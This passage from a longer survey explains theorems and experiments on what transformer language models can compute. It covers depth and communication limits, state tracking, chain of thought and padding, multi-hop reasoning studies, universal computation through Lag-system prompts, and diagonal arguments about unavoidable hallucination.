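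The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. Over randomly chosen lists and questions, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n), where R is the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. In the example, this minimum is close to zero just past the threshold, about 10% at 20,000 entries, and below one third however long the lists are. At 20,000 entries, the theorem therefore rules out 95% accuracy but not 85%. The theorem also depends on the lists being random, because Faye could convey the whole list in a few bits if every grandmother had the same birthday.

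As Peng and colleagues point out, the list of grandmothers hardly matters to the proof, because the proof sets no limit on the length of Grace's message. The same reasoning applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer has to appear at the last token. In a one-layer network, the query that a head uses at the last token to score other positions depends only on that token, which does not contain Einstein's name. A two-layer network can bring the name to the last token in one layer and use it to find the birthplace in the next. Current language models have dozens of layers, so this theorem does not apply to any of them.

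### What one more layer buys

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Its task is a longer chain of lookups, in which each lookup uses the previous result and a new piece of the question. The prompt gives the lists in the reverse of the order in which the model must use them. Tokens in a decoder can draw only on earlier text, so those in the first list in the prompt carry no information about which of its entries will be needed. Each layer allows one round of messages between the lists, and a chain of L lookups needs more than L rounds unless the messages are very long.

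For a prompt of n tokens, they proved that a decoder with L layers fails at the L-step task whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

This limit is the first for networks with several layers that does not rest on unproven conjectures about computation. The proof depends on the one-way flow of information in a decoder. Chen and colleagues show that a similar bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, and that an encoder can do their task with a number of layers that grows only as log L.

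Adding one layer to the decoder greatly reduces the size it needs for this task. With L layers, its size has to grow as a power of the prompt length. With L + 1 layers, a constant number of heads is enough, and the length of the vectors has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the prompt length. That logarithm is about 20 for a prompt of a million tokens. A network with a single layer can also do the task if it writes out L intermediate results.

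The theorem also applies only to prompts far longer than any that people use. For one layer, the exponent in the formula is 1/16, so a prompt must reach about 10^85 tokens before the theorem proves that the layer in the example above fails. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256 and the required length is about 10^1355 tokens. The true thresholds may be far lower, since the argument for a single layer gave a threshold of 14,350 entries on a similar task. But this proof establishes only that a threshold exists for every fixed depth.

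Popular accounts have sometimes left out these conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* says that some compositional problems will always be beyond transformer-based language models, which is correct for a model of fixed size that has to answer at once. The article describes chain of thought as a way to raise the limit, but Chen and colleagues prove that it removes the limit for the task in the theorem.

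### Shuffling five objects

Some tasks seem to need more successive steps as the input gets longer, so no fixed number of layers would be enough. The standard example is shuffling. Five cups of different colours stand in a row, and each instruction rearranges them, for example by moving the first cup to the end. The task is to give their order after n instructions. Researchers call this state tracking, because the answer is the current state of something the text keeps changing. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so a machine with 120 states can do the task by reading the instructions one at a time. Experiments usually use only the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce, known as the group A5.

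Parity is also a state-tracking task, with two states, but it has a shortcut. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so a network can count the 1s. Counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to track the cups, because the order of the shuffles can change the result. For example, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

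There is still a faster method than going through the shuffles one by one. Two consecutive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so one can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Each round halves the number of shuffles, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 to one.

The method puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that can be solved by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows at most logarithmically with input length. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that shuffling five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, because one can translate every problem in the class into a question about shuffles. His construction does not work with fewer than five objects.

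NC1 contains all of TC0, the class that bounds what a transformer can solve in one forward pass. If a transformer could track five cups through any number of shuffles in one pass, the task would be in TC0, and by Barrington's theorem so would everything else in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 is the larger class, but nobody has proved it. The claim that transformers cannot track the cups in one pass therefore rests on a conjecture, whereas the result that parity lies outside AC0 was proved in 1984.

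Peng and colleagues used the same kind of argument for other tasks. They observed that one can compute a forward pass with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt length. If a different conjecture holds, this is too little memory to decide in general whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal. They describe such results as "mere warnings" because they rest on conjectures and apply only beyond some unknown input size.

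### What extra computation buys

All these limits hold for models with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought. Several theorems establish how the limits change when a test allows more layers or a chain of thought.

The cups problem becomes easy if the model can write down the new order after each shuffle, because each step then needs only the previous order and the next instruction. The number of written steps is proportional to the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer that writes only a number of tokens proportional to log n still cannot solve anything outside TC0. A text that short, in a fixed vocabulary, can take only polynomially many forms, and a constant-depth circuit could check all of them in parallel. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a transformer can run any polynomial-time algorithm if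 it can write a polynomial number of steps.

A test can also allow blank tokens, called padding, after the question. The model does not choose these tokens, so unlike a chain of thought they carry no intermediate results forward, but the network computes a vector at each one, which gives it more room to work in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Without padding, TC0 is only an upper bound. The proof uses an idealised form of attention that averages over the positions with the highest score. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same class for the soft attention that real models use, and finds that making the network wider does not expand it. Precision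 still matters, as it does without padding. If it stays constant as the input grows, the network can solve only problems in AC0, even with any polynomial amount of padding.

Adding layers is the most economical remedy for the cups, because each round of combining shuffles takes a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* gives a construction with 4⌈log n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That comes to 29 layers for 64 shuffles and 77 layers for 262,144. A model with 32 layers, like the smaller Llama models, could therefore track 64 shuffles in one forward pass if its weights were right, and a model with 80 layers could track more than a quarter of a million. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignore the rounding.)

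| Extra resource | Amount, for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed number of layers | Only problems in TC0 |
| Chain of thought | Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Chain of thought | Proportional to n | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Chain of thought | A power of n | Every problem that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |
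| Padding | A power of n | Exactly TC0, or exactly AC0 if precision stays constant |
| Width | A power of n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Depth | Proportional to log n | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states |
| Depth and padding | Layers proportional to log n, blanks a power of n | Exactly TC1, the class like TC0 whose circuits have depth proportional to log n |

The last row includes deciding whether a network of roads connects two towns, a task theorists use as a model of multi-step reasoning. A construction with 32 layers can do this for networks of up to 128 towns, but it also needs 128³ blank tokens, or about two million. The claim that a model of ordinary depth can express the task therefore depends on a number of blank tokens that few tests would allow.

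It is also hard to tell which row of the table applies to a particular test, because the amounts in the table describe how a resource grows as inputs get longer. If a model writes 200 tokens to answer a 1,000-token question, nobody can classify that chain of thought as logarithmic or linear without seeing how much the model writes on longer questions.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

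The best-known evidence that trained models struggle with composition came from Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023). According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. They also tested it on logic puzzles that require working out from clues who lives in each of a row of houses and who owns which pet. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five.

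Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications to test whether it had seen too few examples. The model did very well on new problems of the sizes in its training data, which included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit products, but it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit products right. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the algorithm for multiplication.

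None of these theorems rules out multiplication, which complexity theorists have known since the 1980s to be in TC0 for numbers of any length. Peng and colleagues thought that their conditional theorem went a long way towards explaining results like GPT-3's, because multiplication can be described as evaluating a circuit, and they classed circuit evaluation in general as out of reach. But multiplication is an easy special case of that problem, and GPT-3's results look more like a failure of length generalization. The scores describe models from 2023 and are not evidence about current ones.

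### Two hops through three people

A much simpler test gives a cleaner comparison with the theorems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. In each prompt, he gave the models the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

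No model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The same transformers answered more than 60% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so they were not generally incompetent.

The lists here have three entries and the largest of these models have 32 layers, whereas the single-layer theorem begins to apply at about 14,000 entries. The theory does not rule out two lookups by such a network, so the obstacle must be what the models learned from their training text. Allen-Zhu also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning the solution, since networks that can do the task exist. He recommends adding examples of reasoning over the prompt to the training data from an early stage. His models were trained only to predict web text, so the result does not carry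 over to commercial models, whose developers also train them extensively on reasoning.

### How much data each hop needs

Facts can also come from a model's weights instead of its prompt. The communication theorems do not cover this case, because they limit only how much information from a list in the prompt can reach the answer.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, studied it with invented facts, which let them control exactly what each model had seen. They made up 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and trained networks from scratch with the smallest GPT-2 design. The training data contained every individual fact and a sample of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The networks had to give the name immediately, and the test used questions outside that sample.

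With 20,000 two-hop questions in training, the networks answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. With the same number of three-hop questions, accuracy was 2.5%, and the networks needed ten times as many to reach 94.6%. On four-hop questions, accuracy was 6.3% with fifty times as many and 100% with a hundred times as many. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, the multiples needed were five for three hops and twenty for four.

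Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. Three points on a coarse scale cannot establish that, but the researchers did trace the cause of the growth. With 20 relations, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the networks learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, so the number of combinations mattered much more than the number of facts to chain together. The share of all possible questions needed for training fell with each hop, from no more than a half for two hops to a quarter for three and an eighth for four.

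The order of training made a large difference too. Networks that began with two-hop questions and moved on to harder ones needed only twice the original number of three-hop questions and five times the original number of four-hop questions. Networks with the same architecture and total number of training steps that saw all the questions mixed together did only modestly better than the baseline. Training in order of difficulty removed a failure at four hops that had persisted with fifty times the data, and it used only a tenth as much. Without that result, the failure would have looked like a firm limit of the architecture.

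Yao and colleagues also looked inside a trained network. At the last token before the answer, successive layers represented the intermediate people one after another, and replacing one of these representations changed the answer. This suggests that the network does roughly one lookup at a time and so needs more layers for more hops. They also proved that if the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question is about, a network needs at least k/(8pdH) layers for k hops in the worst case. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads (H), 768 hidden units (d) and 16-bit numbers (p), the bound requires a second layer only beyond a million hops. It therefore supports the general claim about depth but does not help explain why four hops were hard.

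### Larger models answering without written steps

Results on large pretrained models are harder to interpret, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text the models were trained on. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" without retrieving the year, because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text. They therefore excluded questions where the first and last items might have appeared together in training.

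*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing anything down, but they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned before fine-tuning. Success in the second case is strong evidence that a model combined the facts internally, because the training text cannot have contained the combination. It also makes the failure with two invented facts hard to attribute to the architecture, since both tasks require the same number of hops. How a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use that fact partway through a computation.

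With ordinary questions too, models can answer every single-hop question correctly and still get the combined question wrong. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) analyses such cases and questions whether large models retrieve the facts in the layer-by-layer order that Yao and colleagues found in their small network.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares the most recent frontier models' answers with and without written reasoning in competition mathematics, science and programming. Models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did substantially better with written reasoning. Astra also appeared to handle elementary steps internally and write out only the crucial ones. These comparisons show that written steps still help the strongest models, but because they test whole problems, they do not measure how many hops such a model can make in one forward pass.

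### Where the theory predicts the point of failure

The theorems correctly predict that written steps help and that longer chains are harder, but almost any account of these models would predict the same. Models also fail at sizes where the theorems do not rule out success. A closer test would be whether the theory can predict how much longer the inputs can get as the network gets deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal ran such a test on the five-object task by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They recorded the furthest position at which each network still gave the right order at least 95% of the time. If depth is the obstacle, each doubling of that distance should require a constant number of extra layers. Each doubling took about 4.8 more layers, and a straight line fitted to the results accounted for 93% of the variation. By that fit,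 a 6-layer network can track about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer network about 310.

They also varied the width while keeping the depth at six layers. According to the theory, extra width should help very little. Each doubling added only about seven shuffles to the distance, which rose from roughly 9 at a width of 128 to roughly 30 at 1,024.

This is much better evidence for a limit of expressivity than a low score on one model, because the point of failure moved with depth as the theory predicts. The theory did not give the exact numbers, though. The paper's construction needs 41 layers to track 310 shuffles, while trained networks did it with about 24. The experiment also made learning easier than most tests do. The training data gave the correct order after every shuffle, not just the last, and Merrill and Sabharwal kept the best result from several runs at each size. With labels only at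 the end, the same networks might have failed after far fewer shuffles for reasons unrelated to depth.

No comparable experiment separates the causes of the two-hop failures in Allen-Zhu's models. Only his largest transformers did better than guessing, and they were both deeper than the others (32 layers, compared with 24 and 26) and wider (vectors of length 4,096, compared with 2,048 and 3,072). Their partial success could have come from either difference.

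## Theorems about all language models: universal computation and unavoidable error

The limits on depth apply to a model that must answer in one forward pass, and a long enough chain of thought removes them. Some theorists have proved that a language model can run any program, and others that every language model must give wrong answers. The practical meaning of both results is easier to see with an ordinary job, such as drawing up a four-week rota for 40 nurses that respects rules about rest, leave and qualifications.

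### How a language model can run any program

The usual standard for "any program" is the Turing machine, a model of computation that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which states that such machines can carry out any procedure that any computer can. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is written on its tape.

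Most earlier proofs that transformers can perform universal computation relied on specially constructed weights, so they revealed little about any model in use. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved it for an existing model, a version of Meta's Llama 4 that anyone can download.

A general-purpose computer needs memory that can grow, but a language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. In the proof, the memory is a string of symbols stored outside the model. Software gives the model the first two symbols, adds its output to the end of the string, and moves forward by one symbol. Ordinary text generation also adds each output to the end, but it drops the beginning of text that grows too long. The proof's procedure reads from the beginning, so the model eventually processes every symbol.

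The procedure works the same way as a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963. Its rules specify what to add to the end of a string, given the symbols at its start. After each addition, the system deletes the first symbol. With the rules AB → C and BC → DA, for example, the string ABC becomes BCC, then CCDA.

A Lag system deletes one symbol at each step, so a rule that adds one symbol leaves the string the same length. If every rule did this, the string, which serves as the system's memory, could never grow longer than the input. Rules that add two symbols let it grow. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that a Lag system with such rules can simulate any Turing machine. They translated a small universal machine into 2,027 rules and found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply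 every one.

The 2026 proof uses a more compact translation, with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. The machine it simulates has 15 states and only two tape symbols, but a Lag system has no internal state, so its string must record both the machine's state and its tape contents. Only 14 of the rules add two symbols.

Lewandowski and his colleagues represented each symbol by a pair of tokens and put all the rules in the system prompt, the instructions that precede every query. An automated search revised this prompt, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until Llama 4 applied all 1,857 correctly. The researchers also removed all randomness from the choice of tokens, so the model would always respond to the same two symbols in the same way. Each step of a computation depends only on two symbols, so a model that applies every rule correctly will also carry out any sequence of them correctly,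 and this finite test therefore supports a claim about infinitely many inputs.

The guarantee depends on perfect accuracy. A model that applied each rule correctly 99.99% of the time would get through 10,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

### The same result for untrained networks

Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the exercise with networks whose weights were random and fixed. These networks cannot follow written instructions, so in place of a prompt the researchers trained two other networks, an encoder that turned each Lag symbol into an input for the random network and a decoder that turned its outputs back into symbols. They adjusted both until the random network's responses matched all the rules.

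They tried three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network (which reads its input one item at a time and carries a summary forward) and a network that updates some of its own weights as it reads. With vectors of length 64, the method succeeded in every run for every design, across 30 sets of random weights. This is less surprising given that the 249 vectors contain nearly 16,000 numbers, which is ample for satisfying 1,857 rules. The random network combines the two symbols, but training fits the codebook to the rules.

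From these results, the researchers infer that training makes language models easier to program but does not give them their computational power. Training lets people program the models in ordinary language instead of a specially constructed code. The researchers also infer that published failures at planning, logic and mathematics are not evidence of inherent computational limits. If some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, failing to get the behaviour can "in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering".

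### Whether failures are failures of prompting

The proof implies that if a computer can reason, nobody can show that Llama 4 is unable to reason when run in this way with unlimited memory and time. The inference about published failures is much weaker, because the tests behind them did not run models in this way or give them unlimited resources.

The need for unlimited memory is the least serious objection, since laptops also have finite memory and people reasonably call them general-purpose computers. But a laptop contains its own memory, whereas here the software outside the model stores the string, selects the next two symbols, repeats the instructions and decides where to put the answer. The model only has to find the right rule in a list it has just read. A clerk with a printed copy of the list could also run any program by looking up each pair and writing down the result, but this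 would not show that the list can plan or reason.

Schuurmans and colleagues tried to reduce the role of outside software. Schuurmans's earlier proof used a separate program to interpret the model's output and manage an external memory, and they acknowledged that this program took over some of the computation. The newer procedure is much simpler and closer to ordinary text generation, but it still differs from what happens when someone types a question into a chatbot. A test that forbids the procedure gives the model different resources to work with.

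Running time is a more practical obstacle. The model handles one position in the string per query, so one pass through 1,000 symbols takes about 1,000 queries. Listing every rule in full in the prompt takes more than 11,000 tokens. Someone could make Llama draw up the nurses' rota by encoding a scheduling program as a string of symbols, but somebody would first have to write the program, and an ordinary computer would run it far faster.

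The result for random networks is the strongest reason to reject the inference. A random network asked for a rota will produce gibberish. By the same reasoning, this would also be a failure of prompting, because a suitable input exists. An explanation that covers both a random network and the best commercial model cannot account for the difference between them. Lewandowski and colleagues call this difference programmability, the ease of finding a suitable prompt. Most claims about what a model cannot do are then claims about its programmability, and the proof places no lower bound on that.

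### What prompts cannot do

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study how hard it is to find a suitable prompt. They consider a transformer with fixed weights and a finite list of questions with required answers, with the same prompt placed before every question. They prove that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length produces all the required answers is NP-complete, even when the list contains a single question. A fast method for deciding this would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, no fast method for deciding this exists.

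The proof converts a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can always determine whether a working prompt exists for an arbitrary model and task. An evaluator who has tried many prompts without success therefore cannot count on a fast general algorithm to check the rest. However, the transformers built for the proof need not resemble commercial models, and the automated search for Llama's prompt did succeed.

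Short prompts can make only a tiny fraction of possible answers likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^50 prompts of ten tokens and 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and for a given question each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not. Most of those answers are meaningless, so this does not show that ten tokens are too few to get a sensible one.

A prompt can also be too long. Attention computes weighted averages, so a question of fixed length has less influence as the prompt before it grows. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a long enough prompt, the transformer gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. They do not give a length at which this happens in a real model. Llama 4 distinguished all 1,857 pairs of symbols after reading the full list of rules, so the effect was not a problem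 for that model at that length.

A prompt that works on a set of examples may fail on new ones, particularly if someone chose it by searching. One formula guarantees that accuracy on the examples will be close to general accuracy, given enough examples for the prompt's length. For prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it requires about 945,000 examples to keep the two within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer examples are often enough. The concern is still reasonable, because a long prompt can contain the answers to the test questions and so score highly without showing any general ability.

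*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves a limit that holds even for a perfect model. It treats the prompt as a channel that carries limited information about what the user wants. In the paper's example, a patient's pain can have any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale, so every value between 0.3 and 0.4 produces the same report. The best guess from that report is 0.35, which is usually slightly wrong, and training cannot correct the error.

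A human doctor with only the report would have the same difficulty, so the limit is in the information the test provides. Missing information is still a common reason for failure. If the manager who asks for the rota forgets to mention that two nurses cannot work nights, even a perfect scheduler may assign them to nights. Mguni and colleagues also prove that safety rules can cause unavoidable error. If a medical system may never put the chance of an emergency above 60%, it will be wrong about a patient whose chance is 90%. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this error would not show that the underlying model cannot estimate the chance.

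### Whether models can learn to reason universally

A language model that acts as a universal computer by following rules in its prompt has not learned a general method of reasoning. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can learn such a method from short examples and use it on longer ones.

They find that it probably cannot, if its vocabulary is fixed and it represents positions in a standard way. Their proof uses C-RASP, the language of counting programs that theorists use to predict length generalization. They show that any problem a C-RASP program can decide with a chain of thought is still in TC0, the class that contains every problem a single forward pass can solve. Under an idealised account of training, a model that learns a problem outside TC0 from short examples must therefore fail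 on some longer ones. Most theorists believe that tracking the five cups is outside TC0, so a model that learns from short series of shuffles to write down the order after each shuffle may still fail on long series.

The theorem does not specify how much longer the failing examples are. It also assumes a learner that always finds the simplest solution consistent with its training data, and real training only approximates this.

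Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to copying an arbitrary string and finding the most recent value of something, two operations that a chain of thought often needs. They give each position in the memory its own token, called a signpost, so the model can find the position by name. The chain of thought then records changes instead of values. If a memory cell starts at 0 and the text so far records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, its current value must be 1. The model can work this out by counting, which does extend to longer inputs.

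With signposts, a transformer can provably learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that extends to longer computations. The chain of thought grows only in proportion to the machine's running time, but the vocabulary has to grow with the problem. In experiments, small transformers trained from scratch failed to extend their chains of thought to longer cases of parity, shuffling and evaluating logical formulas, and adding signposts improved the results. Putting similar formatting in the prompt also helped existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

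This theorem bears most directly on the rota. A model that has learned from rotas for 10 nurses may express a general method and still make errors with 40. As a practical remedy, the manager could give every shift a unique label and ask the model to log each change to the schedule.

### Why every model must be wrong about something

The best-known proof that models must fail is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Hallucination usually means a plausible but false statement by a language model. The paper uses a simpler definition, which assumes a function that assigns one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates if it fails to reproduce that function exactly.

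The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions, then defines the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. The table below shows the argument for three models whose answers are whole numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
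|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model B | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 9 | **2** |
| Correct answers, first version | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Correct answers, second version | 5 | 10 | 8 |

In the first version, the correct answer to each question is one more than the bold number above it. Model A is therefore wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. With an endless list of models and questions, the same rule makes every model on the list wrong at least once.

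The second version makes each model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 1 must differ from model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 from the answers of A and B, and the correct answer to question 3 from the answers of A, B and C. Each correct answer can therefore be one more than the largest answer it must differ from. If the list continues, model A is wrong about every question, model B about every question from the second onwards, and model C about every question from the third onwards.

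The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so the argument still applies after further training. It also applies to larger models and combinations of models, because they can be on the list too. The argument requires only that a computer could generate the list, which is possible for all models that run within some fixed type of time limit. Xu and colleagues then apply the argument to each computable model on its own and show that for any such model there is some set of correct answers it does not reproduce.

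Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. A, B and C could be calculators, search engines or chess programs. The argument would also apply to people if human thought is computable. It therefore gives no reason to trust a language model less than any other program that has to answer the same questions.

The proof also does not establish that any model is wrong about the real world. It takes the models first and then invents correct answers to contradict them, so it shows only that for every model there is a possible set of correct answers that would make it wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) overlooks this when it restates the argument and concludes that every model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some questions. But if all the questions were sums of whole numbers, a short program could answer every one correctly.

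There are real problems that no computer can solve. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A model that always answered this question with "yes" or "no" would be wrong about infinitely many programs. (If it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of exceptions could correct it, which would contradict Turing's theorem.) But a model could also say that it doesn't know, and Xu and colleagues accept that declining to answer is not hallucinating. They also exempt models that get information about the correct answers from outside, such as from a database or a search engine.

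They conclude that nobody should let language models make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as human control. That may be good advice, but the diagonal argument is a poor reason for it, because the argument would apply equally to the software that controls an aircraft. The argument has no consequences for the nurses' rota, because the rules are finite and a simple program can check whether a rota breaks any of them.

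### How often the unavoidable errors occur

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, illustrate this with whole numbers drawn at random, where each number is half as likely as the one before. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 30, but the chance of drawing any of them is less than one in a billion.

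Xu and colleagues had constructed sets of correct answers for which either the models on a particular list or one chosen model would give wrong answers. Suzuki and colleagues first strengthen this result by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model wrong infinitely often, although no computer could produce those answers. They then prove that for any set of correct answers and any probability distribution over questions, some training method makes the probability of an error arbitrarily small, given enough accurate data.

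The method is to memorise every question and answer in the training data and return an empty answer to any other question. Very long questions are rare, so with enough data, the training set will include nearly every question that people are likely to ask.

The amount of data required is enormous. Suppose that questions are written in an alphabet of 27 characters and that 99% of them are at most ten characters long. To be 97% sure of an error rate below 3%, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires about 2 × 10^19 examples. This number grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and they prove that no other method can do much better without assumptions about how the answers are related. They argue, without recommending memorisation, that errors in practice must come from a model's data or training method, because the diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate of practically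 zero.

This reply succeeds as a criticism of the diagonal argument, but it does not show that hallucinations can be eliminated in practice, because it relies on data that nobody could collect. Its measure of error is also an average over the questions people are likely to ask, so even a tiny error rate offers little protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that make the system fail.

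### Tasks that take too long

Time limits give a more concrete reason for failure. Xu and colleagues list tasks that a model cannot always complete if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters, and each extra letter doubles the number. For large n, any system with such a time limit must fail because it cannot finish writing the answer in time.

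Their other examples include deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. This problem is NP-complete, so the claim that models cannot always solve it depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The claim also concerns the hardest large cases. Timetabling problems such as scheduling nurses are also NP-complete in their general form, but hospitals still produce rotas. The theorem implies that no fast method works for every possible set of nurses and rules, but it does not identify a rota for 40 nurses that a model could not produce.

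Vishal Sikka and Varin Sikka made a more ambitious argument of this type in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). A transformer that reads N tokens and represents each by a vector of length d performs on the order of N²d operations, however hard the question is. Complexity theorists have proved that some tasks take more time than any such limit allows. The Sikkas conclude that a model must fail at tasks above this level of complexity and cannot verify answers to them. They say the same holds for agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks on their own.

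The conclusion is correct if a task takes more operations than the model performs, but it is hard to show that a particular task does. Multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the textbook method. This fits within the quadratic limit because the two tables contain 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N²d is at least 4n⁴d. For n = 100 and d = 4,096, the method takes a million multiplications, while the model performs more than a trillion operations. The model may still get the answer wrong, but the limit on operations would not be the reason.

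The limit also applies to a single forward pass, and a model that writes out its reasoning performs many. The Sikkas reply that each step is still limited and that the number of reasoning tokens is too small for hard tasks. The argument therefore depends on the token budget, which a developer can raise, and on whether the model can pass the work to other software. For the rota, the argument correctly implies that a model cannot search through trillions of schedules in a short reply, but it does not rule out a shortcut or a call to a scheduling program.

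### When the answer has to come first

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one symbol at a time, and this creates another limit. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin et al., 2020) shows that because standard models compute the probabilities for each symbol in polynomial time, they cannot reproduce kinds of text in which the probability of the next symbol is hard to compute, even if the text as a whole is easy to produce by other means.

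Suppose, for example, that a model has to choose two primes at random and write them down, followed by their product. It might choose 53 and 61 and then calculate their product, 3,233. This stays easy when the primes have hundreds of digits, because there are fast ways to find large primes and to multiply them.

Now suppose the model has to write the product first and the two primes afterwards. Once it has written 3,233, it has to work out from that number alone that the primes are 53 and 61, the only two that multiply to 3,233. If it could do this reliably for large primes, anyone could factor a large number by typing it in as the beginning of the model's output. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on factoring being hard.

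The random choice is essential because a model that had memorised one large product and its factors could write them in either order, though it would give the same numbers every time. A model that had memorised all products of a given size could also look up their factors, but the number of products grows exponentially with the number of digits. Lin and colleagues' limit allows for this exception. It holds however much the model is trained, unless the number of stored parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

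Hidden reasoning removes the difficulty if the model is free to choose the primes. It can write 53 and 61 where the user can't see them, compute the product, and then display all three numbers in any order. Similarly, a model that gives a student a polynomial to factor should first choose the factors in its hidden reasoning and then multiply them. To play a guessing game fairly, it should write down its chosen object there before it answers any questions.

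Hidden reasoning doesn't make factoring itself easier. If the user supplies a number with hundreds of digits and asks for its factors, the model did not choose those factors and so cannot recall them. It has to compute them, and no known method can do that with the extra computation that a feasible number of hidden tokens provides. The benefit of hidden reasoning therefore depends on whether the model can do the easy part of the task first.

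Lin and colleagues consider two ways around the limit, hidden text and energy-based models, and both have drawbacks. With hidden text, it becomes hard to compute how likely a model was to produce a given visible text, because that requires adding up the probabilities of all the hidden texts that could have led to it. An energy-based model assigns a score to a complete text. It can easily check that 53 times 61 is 3,233, but generating good texts from the scores is hard.

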